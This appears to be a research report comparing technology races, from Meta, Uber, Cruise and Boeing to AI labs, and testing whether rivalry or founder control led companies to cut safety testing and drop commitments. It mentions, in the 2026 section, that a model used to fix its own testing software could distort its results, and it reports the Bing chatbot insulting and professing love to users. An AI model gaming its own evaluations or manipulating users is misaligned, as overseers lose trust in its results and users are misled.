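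The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and its later report on YouTube.

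After that, Meta mostly settled. It settled a case due for trial in June, so Zuckerberg did not have to testify, according to Claims Journal (2026). On August 26, about a week into another trial at which he was due to testify, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas separately settled for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). In October, Meta settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

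The August settlement with the states bans two of the features Meta had argued over internally. Meta can no longer show users under 18 how many likes a post has or offer them cosmetic surgery filters, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It must also limit these users to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6am unless a parent lifts the restrictions. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion. The full payment equals about a month of that revenue, or less than 1% of it a year over the ten years Meta has to pay.

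Some terms of Meta's settlement with 29 states depend on its competitors. If other social media companies agree to similar limits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its nightly block grows from six hours to nine. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that Meta owes at least $12.1 billion, and will owe another $5 billion only if competitors adopt comparable protections. So Meta accepted stricter limits and a larger bill on the condition that competitors also changed, as the market explanation predicts. The judge doubted that competitors would change, since they were not part of the case, but she approved the settlement the same day, according to Daily Journal.

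Competitors' behaviour makes it harder to blame Zuckerberg alone. The New Mexico court found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share responsibility for the harm. It cited a 2024 survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, against 50% for Instagram. Hired managers have run YouTube since its co-founder Chad Hurley stepped down as chief executive in 2010, and they also built autoplay and endless recommendations. Some founders made safer choices. In July 2021 Pinterest, then run by its co-founder Ben Silbermann, gave up the revenue from all weight-loss advertising.

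### Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Google began developing driverless cars in 2009 and was well ahead when Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, entered the race. Kalanick has said that he considered the technology existential for Uber and that trailing Waymo, as Google's project became known, rankled him, according to Levine and Somerville. Waymo was a real commercial threat because a taxi company that paid no drivers could undercut Uber's fares. The two companies also had earlier ties, as Google's investment arm had put money into Uber in 2013 and a Google executive had sat on Uber's board.

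In 2016 Uber bought Otto, founded by Anthony Levandowski, who had just left Google's driverless car project. Waymo, which grew out of that project, sued Uber over stolen trade secrets. Uber had to give the court scores of pages of messages between Levandowski and Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, according to Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017). In one message, Levandowski wrote that they were in a race they had to win and that "second place is first loser". Kalanick agreed, according to *Ex-Uber CEO grilled about old texts in high-tech heist case* (2018). In another, Levandowski wanted a strategy "to take all the shortcuts we can find", according to CBS News.

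These messages show that both men thought of the work as a race, but Waymo's lawyers chose them to prove theft, and none of them is about how to test cars. Kalanick recalled first hearing the line about second place from his high school football coach. He and Uber denied using Google's technology, and Uber and Waymo settled in February 2018.

A decision Uber made under Kalanick in December 2016 is more relevant to safety. The company put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit California required, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. The state revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which didn't require such a permit.

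Investors forced Kalanick out of Uber in June 2017, and a hired chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, took over that August. Late that year the self-driving unit cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. In March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, warned its leaders by email that the cars were having too many accidents and that some operators were poorly trained. Five days later one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

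The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. At 45 miles an hour, it covered about 370 feet in that time, several times the distance it needed to stop. When the system recognised that a crash was imminent, its design prevented emergency braking and left the response to the operator, who was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking.

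The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described the crash as the last link in a chain of decisions by an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

Uber removed the second operator from its test cars after Kalanick had left, under Khosrowshahi, who had no history of rivalry with Google. This suggests that Kalanick's rivalry with Google was not the main cause. But Khosrowshahi had inherited Kalanick's programme, test site and many of his managers, so Kalanick may still have been partly responsible. After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then returned with two people in each car and Volvo's braking system switched on. It sold the unit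 in December 2020.

Cruise reacted differently to its own accident. General Motors owned most of the company, but Kyle Vogt, who had co-founded it in 2013, was running it again after nearly three years under a hired chief executive. In 2023 Cruise was expanding quickly to compete with Waymo. That October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

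General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Cruise played a video at those meetings, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. The lawyers found no proof of intentional deceit. They blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and found that managers had fixated on correcting reports that a Cruise car had caused the accident.

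The managers were right that another driver had caused the first collision, but their own car then did something dangerous that its designers had not anticipated. The managers treated the news mainly as an unfair attack. Their response resembles the excuses expected from escalation, although any company afraid of losing its licence might respond the same way.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident, and Vogt resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

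Waymo took longer to reach the market. Around 2013 Google's team tested a system that drove on motorways while a person supervised, and cameras recorded employees napping or using their phones. The team dropped the product and worked on cars that would need no supervision, as John Krafcik, then Waymo's hired chief executive, recounted in 2017. Uber's operator was also inattentive when its car killed Herzberg in 2018. Waymo did not offer rides without a human driver to the general public until October 2020.

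Waymo is the only one of the three that still develops its own driverless taxis. In February 2026, when it raised $16 billion, it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Uber now sends some of its customers to Waymo's cars. But Waymo could be patient only because Alphabet could fund eleven years of work with little revenue. Greater care has also not prevented every fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

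### Boeing: a race without a founder

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing's managers had been leaning towards designing an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Within six weeks Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design. Boeing's chief executive, James McNerney, had come from the manufacturer 3M.

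The position of the larger engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose back down, relying on one sensor at a time. Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave Boeing a reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. Pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

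A 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives shows that people inside Boeing received warnings about MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

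A faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing kept the aircraft in service while it worked on new software. The US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing another 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

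Boeing had no founder in charge when it rushed to answer a competitor, played down internal warnings and reacted too slowly to a disaster, much as the other companies did. These habits are therefore not unique to founders. Managers can also feel rivalry towards a company they have competed with for decades, so the Boeing case weakens the claim that founders are special more than the claim that rivalry matters.

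But founders may still differ in how hard they are to replace. Vogt left Cruise within seven weeks of its accident. Boeing's board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg, who had succeeded McNerney, 14 months after the first crash. Zuckerberg has stayed throughout the disclosures and trials, and Meta's other shareholders could not have removed him. Founder control may have less effect on whether a company makes a bad safety decision than on how long the person who made it stays in charge.

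### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Browsers | Social networks | Driverless cars | 737 MAX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders take less care than hired managers | Unclear, since both companies hurried | Unclear, since YouTube's hired managers built similar features | Mixed: Waymo fits, Uber after Kalanick doesn't | No founder, yet the same faults |
| A company far ahead takes more care | No | No | Yes, at Waymo | Not tested |
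| Leaders react too little to bad news about safety | Yes, for years | Yes | Yes, at Uber before the crash and at Cruise | Yes |
| A personal rival provokes more than an equal threat from a stranger | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Leaders accept limits that also bind competitors | Not tested | Yes, under legal pressure | Not tested | Not tested |

No case gives a clear result on rivalry. Netscape, Waymo and Airbus were each the competitor that the other company's leaders most wanted to beat and also its biggest commercial threat, so the effect of rivalry is hard to separate from that of commercial pressure. The strongest evidence of rivalry, in Kalanick's messages, is about how to get ahead of Google, not how much testing to do.

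Escalation of commitment fits Cruise's defensiveness and Boeing's decision to keep flying the 737 MAX. It doesn't fit Gates's handling of MSN, because he abandoned his own plan when a better one appeared. He was slower to respond to bad news about security, perhaps because insecure software mostly harmed customers, while Netscape's success immediately threatened Microsoft's revenue.

The market explanation also fails to account for why Microsoft and Facebook kept putting growth or features first after they had left their competitors far behind, when a comfortable lead should have given them less reason to cut corners. The hazard externality explains this better than the race does, because neglecting safety saves a company money whether or not it has close competitors. Microsoft changed when customers threatened to leave, Meta when juries and states made it pay, and Cruise and Boeing when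 regulators stopped their vehicles from operating.

Overconfidence fits nearly every case, so it is hard to test here. Zuckerberg may have overestimated the safety of cosmetic filters, or he may have judged the evidence reasonably and cared more about free choice than his colleagues did. Boeing's managers overestimated how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS, but that error also saved the company money.

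Four races can't show how often founders sacrifice safety, especially as people remember these races largely because something went wrong. Suppose founders cut corners in 60% of such races and that hired managers do so in 40%. Three randomly chosen founders would then be 3.4 times as likely to have all cut corners as they would be if founders were no different from managers. This ratio doesn't apply to famous failures, which will all involve cut corners whether or not founders differ from managers. Argo AI, a driverless car company that two engineers founded in 2016, closed in 2022 without a fatal crash, and hardly anyone cites it as a lesson about founders.

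One case can still refute a sweeping claim. Boeing shows that a company can hurry into disaster without a founder in charge, and Gates's change of priorities in 2002 shows that a founder can slow his own company down. Comparisons within one company are also less vulnerable to selection, because the market, the product and many of the staff stay the same. Uber changed its chief executive in the middle of the race, and safety got worse before it got better.

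## Whether rivals' moves changed how AI companies tested and released models

We have a better chance of separating personal rivalry from market pressure in AI than in the earlier races, because several lab heads worked together and fell out before they competed, and one of them provoked a reaction before his company had a product to sell.

### How the lab heads became rivals

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, the year before. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with others from the court files and OpenAI's blog posts. Both sides chose what to publish, so the emails may make events seem more dramatic than they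 were.

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind even before it launched publicly. On the morning of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because he thought the company's goal was for one mind to rule the world.

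The founders soon had similar fears about each other. In 2017 they discussed turning OpenAI into a business, and Musk wanted most of the equity and initial control, though he said his control would shrink quickly. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other co-founders, replied that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but the plan would let Musk create one. They also told Altman they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk broke off the talks that day and left the board in February 2018.

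In a January 2018 email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. This was both overplacement and overestimation, since no lab had solved it by 2021 or has solved it since. Musk made the opposite mistake in December 2018, when he put the chance that OpenAI would matter next to Google, without a dramatic change in its execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%". He had earlier failed to get control of OpenAI. He had also told colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, which is the reverse of reference-group neglect.

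Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, then founded Anthropic with six others who had worked there. He has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. Musk started xAI in 2023, sued OpenAI in 2024, and made a hostile $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI in 2025.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So the court never decided whether Altman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk had asked for Altman's removal from the board and, according to Fortune (2026), $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust. A month later, another judge dismissed xAI's separate claim that OpenAI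 had induced an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk and Altman gave the court incompatible histories. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk described himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake that would pass to his children. The exhibits included texts between Musk and Zuckerberg, which SFist (2026) interprets as the two plotting against OpenAI, their shared competitor.

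Altman and Amodei have all three sources of rivalry: similarity, repeated competition and close results. They once worked at the same company, and their companies now sell nearly the same products, release new ones every few months and have traded the lead in revenue. Musk and Altman are similar and have fought repeatedly, but mostly in court, and Grok has never come close to ChatGPT's number of users. Zuckerberg has the least personal history with the others. If rivalry affects safety decisions, the effect should be clearest between OpenAI and Anthropic.

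### The chatbots of 2022 and 2023

Google and Anthropic both had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and both held it back. Google had announced LaMDA in 2021. When employees asked in December 2022 whether the company had missed its chance, managers said that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022. According to The Decoder, a paper co-written by Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic for waiting until another company had released something similar. The paper also suggested that ChatGPT might have set off a "race to the bottom" on safety, and it caused a dispute between Toner and Altman.

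The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks after rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside the company. OpenAI was trying to launch first and didn't know that Anthropic had decided to wait.

OpenAI's reported rush to answer Anthropic's chatbot is the closest thing in the record to a clean test of whether rivalry affected releases. Anthropic was a small company with no customers, while Google had far more money and a similar system. Meta and the start-up Character.AI had both released chatbots to the public in the preceding months, and there is no comparable report of OpenAI rushing to answer them. Still, OpenAI's leaders may have thought that Anthropic's chatbot would be better than those two. In that case, they were reacting to a stronger product, regardless of who had made it.

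OpenAI seems to have underestimated ChatGPT rather than deliberately gambled with safety, and a company can skip its own checks for that reason as well as to win. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from a series it already sold to developers, and its leaders expected little from it. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic's account that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened, and that the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT had a million within five days. Toner has said that the board learned of the launch on Twitter, according to South China Morning Post.

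Microsoft responded next, adding a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot was based on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft had little to lose because Google handled about nine in ten web searches. Within days, the chatbot was insulting users, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft quickly limited the chatbot's conversations and took months to relax the limits.

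Microsoft had been warned about the chatbot before its launch. Fortune (2023) reports that users in India had encountered a troubling version months earlier, and Semafor notes that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian test. OpenAI reportedly told Microsoft to go slowly. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation, which found that the test had bypassed a safety board the two companies ran together and that OpenAI had advised against it. Microsoft's own account says the board's review process covered GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test.

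Satya Nadella, Microsoft's hired chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, framed a product decision as a race in a private email, part of which The New York Times later published. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later, and said that the first company to launch would win in the long run, sometimes with a head start of a matter of weeks.

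Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard before its release called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of Google's responsible AI group overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that she had passed a fuller analysis to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, with a waiting list.

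OpenAI spent much longer preparing GPT-4 for release during these same months. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and testers had up to six months with it. A person familiar with the tests said, in a report carried by Windows Central, that testers found dangerous abilities two months in. OpenAI kept testing for months after ChatGPT had made the company famous and Google had begun to hurry. But no model on the market matched GPT-4, and ChatGPT was bringing in users without it. Microsoft also used GPT-4 early in Bing, so some of the public used the model before OpenAI considered it ready.

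### From six months to a few days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google. Its sources said the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams begged Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, even when the commercial teams objected, but this time she said the date could not move.

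Murati's earlier delays are a useful comparison because they involved the same company, executive and request, but in the later case a competitor had an event on a known date. The market explanation can account for this difference only if a day's headlines were very valuable. OpenAI denies the account and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

The company's defence is better than the story of the launch party suggests. Its testers expected the model to pass. According to the Sun Journal, they had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. They rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. So although OpenAI had fixed the launch date, it could still have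 changed which version it released, and it could have held the party either way. Even so, a member of the testing team called the timing "squeezed" and said the company had resolved not to do it that way again.

OpenAI released GPT-4o before testing had quite finished, though a preliminary assessment had judged the model safe. Kahn and colleagues report that a researcher later found its persuasiveness seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for release. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the later test and stood by its original rating of medium risk.

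Two lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users repeat the claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's launch. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that Altman moved the launch forward to compete with Google, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team. That complaint quotes the same remark about the launch party that the newspapers published, so it adds little independent evidence about the tests. The rushed tests were for catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, so more time for them might not have revealed how GPT-4o would treat a person in crisis.

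OpenAI released its next big model, o1, in September 2024, when it had no rival launch to respond to. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed for a quick release mainly to show investors that OpenAI was still in front, while the company was raising up to $7 billion. Some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough. A team was still refining the model weeks after its release, although OpenAI normally finishes that work before releasing a model. Two members of the board's safety committee said that OpenAI had tested o1 rigorously and released it safely. If the source is right, fundraising explains the quick release better than rivalry does.

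Sworn testimony also describes how OpenAI handled reviews, though it does not address competitors. Murati told the court in 2026 that Altman had said the legal department did not think a new GPT model needed to go before the safety board. She checked with the company's top lawyer, whose account differed from Altman's, and sent the model to the board for review anyway. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

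By April 2025, some testers had only days to test o3, the successor to o1. People told the Financial Times that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In February, Altman had said OpenAI would not release o3 separately. He reversed this on April 4, ten days after Google launched a strong competitor, though the reason he gave was that the next model, GPT-5, was harder to put together than expected.

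OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. That is plausible, and a simple model shows how much faster they would have to be. If testers need 60 days on average to find a certain dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking, they have a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only an 11% chance in one week. If automation made them ten times as fast, their chance in one week would rise to 69%. They would have to be about 26 times as fast to match the six-month chance. Some abilities take time to discover because people have to think of new ways to use a model, and automated tests help less with that.

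### Google and xAI in 2025

The strong competitor was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on March 25, 2025. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025), but released it without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google called the release experimental, though within days it opened the model to all users of its Gemini app.

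Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager", while Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report with the final version. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added on April 28 that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its safety commitments (Fortune, 2025).

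Google said it had tested the model before release, and it may only have delayed writing up the results, so the late model card doesn't prove that it tested less. But when a company publishes its results late, outsiders can't point out a gap in the tests until the model is already in use.

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. OpenAI was expected to release GPT-5 that summer, and did so four weeks later. xAI published no safety report with Grok 4, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly for that. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous abilities, and a model card appeared in August. Musk's control of xAI was nearly complete and it was a latecomer with few users, so founder control and a weak position both predict haste here, and the case can't tell them apart.

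### The releases of 2026

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The day before, Altman had called Anthropic's new television ads, which mocked advertising in chatbots, "clearly dishonest". Neither company could have prepared a major model overnight, so the quarrel can explain at most why they chose that day.

Anthropic's leader speaks of a race to the top, but the company's staff were short of time when they tested Opus 4.6. According to its safety report, this was partly why they used the model itself to fix faults in the software that tested it. They acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such an opportunity to distort its own results.

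Two months later Anthropic made the opposite decision and limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at breaking into software. Only selected organisations could use it, so that they could repair their systems first. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

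A lab gives up less by holding back a product than by halting research, because it can still use the model for its own work. It can also have commercial reasons to hold a model back, since a very large model is expensive to run and calling it too dangerous to sell advertises how strong it is. OpenAI also had an unreleased system, more powerful than its Astra model, which it revealed in September 2026 had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios. A company may keep a model private out of caution or because it isn't finished.

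### Did companies test less when they were behind?

| Decision | Company's position | Similar rival product out or expected | Testing or restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, LaMDA, 2021–22 | Ahead | None | Kept from the public |
| Anthropic, Claude, 2022 | Among the leaders | None | Held back until after ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2022–23 | Ahead | None as strong | Up to six months of tests |
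| OpenAI, ChatGPT, November 2022 | Among the leaders | Anthropic's, by rumour | Launched within weeks |
| Microsoft, Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Far behind in search | ChatGPT and Bard | Released despite warnings |
| Google, Bard, March 2023 | Behind | ChatGPT and Bing | Risk reviewers overruled |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, May 2024 | Ahead | Google's, a day later | Seven to nine days of tests |
| OpenAI, o1, September 2024 | Ahead | None | Released before staff had finished refining it |
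| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Behind in users | Several | Length unknown, card three weeks late |
| OpenAI, o3, April 2025 | Ahead in users | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Days for some testers |
| xAI, Grok 4, July 2025 | Behind in users | GPT-5 | Length unknown, card a month late |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Among the leaders | OpenAI's, the same day | Some tests short of time |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ahead in hacking ability | None as strong | Selected organisations only |

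Of these 13 decisions, the four on LaMDA, the first Claude, GPT-4 and Mythos Preview show clear restraint. Companies that were ahead or among the leaders made all four, and companies that were behind made four of the other nine. This fits the idea that companies that are behind take less care, but if position made no difference, chance would still produce such a split about 18% of the time. Being ahead also didn't guarantee restraint, since OpenAI led the market when it rushed GPT-4o.

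Restraint was more closely associated with whether a rival had a similar product. Companies showed restraint in four of the five cases where no rival had one and in none of the eight where a rival did. Chance would produce that split less than 1% of the time. The pattern also resembles the laboratory race, in which an opponent's last move predicted unsafe choices better than falling behind did.

These figures are less reliable than experimental results because anyone who sorts the cases already knows how they turned out, and rushed tests get more press coverage. Rival launches are also so common now that one will precede almost any decision. If four competitors each release six notable models a year at random times, there is a 60% chance of at least one launch in any two-week period. Companies also rarely publish how long they tested a model.

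Companies that held back their models seem to have lost less than talk of a race would suggest. OpenAI lost little by testing GPT-4 for so long, because it was still ahead when it finished. Anthropic probably lost the most, since it gave up the chance to have the best-known chatbot, and in 2026 Claude still had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's users. Yet Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's in the same quarter that it restricted Mythos Preview. Google's delay in releasing LaMDA gave OpenAI its opportunity, although the one-day fall in Alphabet's value followed a mistake Google made when it rushed.

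### Founders and hired managers

GPT-4 allows an unusually direct comparison because two companies handled the same model in the same months. OpenAI, run by a founder, tested it for up to half a year and advised Microsoft, its partner, to wait. Microsoft, run by a hired manager, released it to the public first. If founders were more reckless, we would expect the opposite. However, Microsoft was the challenger in search while OpenAI had a lead to protect, so their competitive positions could explain the difference.

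Google is a less clear example of a company without founders in charge, because Sundar Pichai asked its controlling founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help respond to ChatGPT. In February 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Brin told staff in a memo that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working 60 hours a week.

The largest changes happened under leaders who stayed in their jobs. Pichai ran Google both when it kept LaMDA private and when it hurried Bard out a few months later. Altman ran OpenAI both when it tested GPT-4 for months and when it tested GPT-4o for about a week. The competition changed between these decisions, but neither man's character is likely to have changed that much in so short a time. A leader's psychology could still affect how strongly a company reacts to a rival, but measuring that would require different leaders to face the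 same launch from the same position, which hasn't happened so far.

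## Whether AI companies kept safety commitments that became costly

AI companies made most of their safety promises before they knew how hard it would be to keep them. Researchers can therefore use the companies' later revisions to test whether escalation of commitment leads them to loosen limits that would delay a model.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its charter, published in April 2018 according to Willison (2026), OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

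Keeping the promise required little sacrifice in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit without a commercial product. By October 2025 the business was worth about $500 billion, and OpenAI had not mentioned the promise in its first plan to reorganise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the whole charter before they would agree not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group critical of the reorganisation, quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, and the group says it would have to be there to be legally binding.

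Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published that April, set out a new list of principles and left the promise out. Altman expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. His general reason for changing principles was that the future is unpredictable and OpenAI must update its positions as it learns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors earlier that month that its computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic, which was gaining ground. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

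OpenAI has not clearly broken this promise, because it alone judges whether another project is careful enough and close enough to AGI. That discretion makes the promise easy to keep but nearly useless against overplacement, since a leader who overrates his own lab is unlikely to conclude that a competitor is both safer and further ahead.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured as of that month. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

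Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had never specified whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end, so the company could have argued that it still had time, but that argument became hard to sustain once it dissolved the team.

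The pledge was also becoming easier to keep, because it covered a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would equal less than 7% of its capacity after one year and about 2% after two. Escalation doesn't explain this failure well, since nobody had to defend a failing plan. A simpler explanation is that chips were scarce while ChatGPT was growing.

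### The board that dismissed a founder

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no examples. According to a gentic.news summary of a New Yorker investigation, Sutskever, one of the four, had compiled about 70 pages of evidence, including internal messages, and sent it to other directors in disappearing messages.

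The board had complete formal power, since Altman had no shares to vote and the investors had no say. But within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion and would probably have collapsed with the company.

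Late on November 21 OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Reuters reported that while Altman was out, the board had asked Amodei to run OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, and that he had declined. This was probably the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a competitor, a possibility described in its charter.

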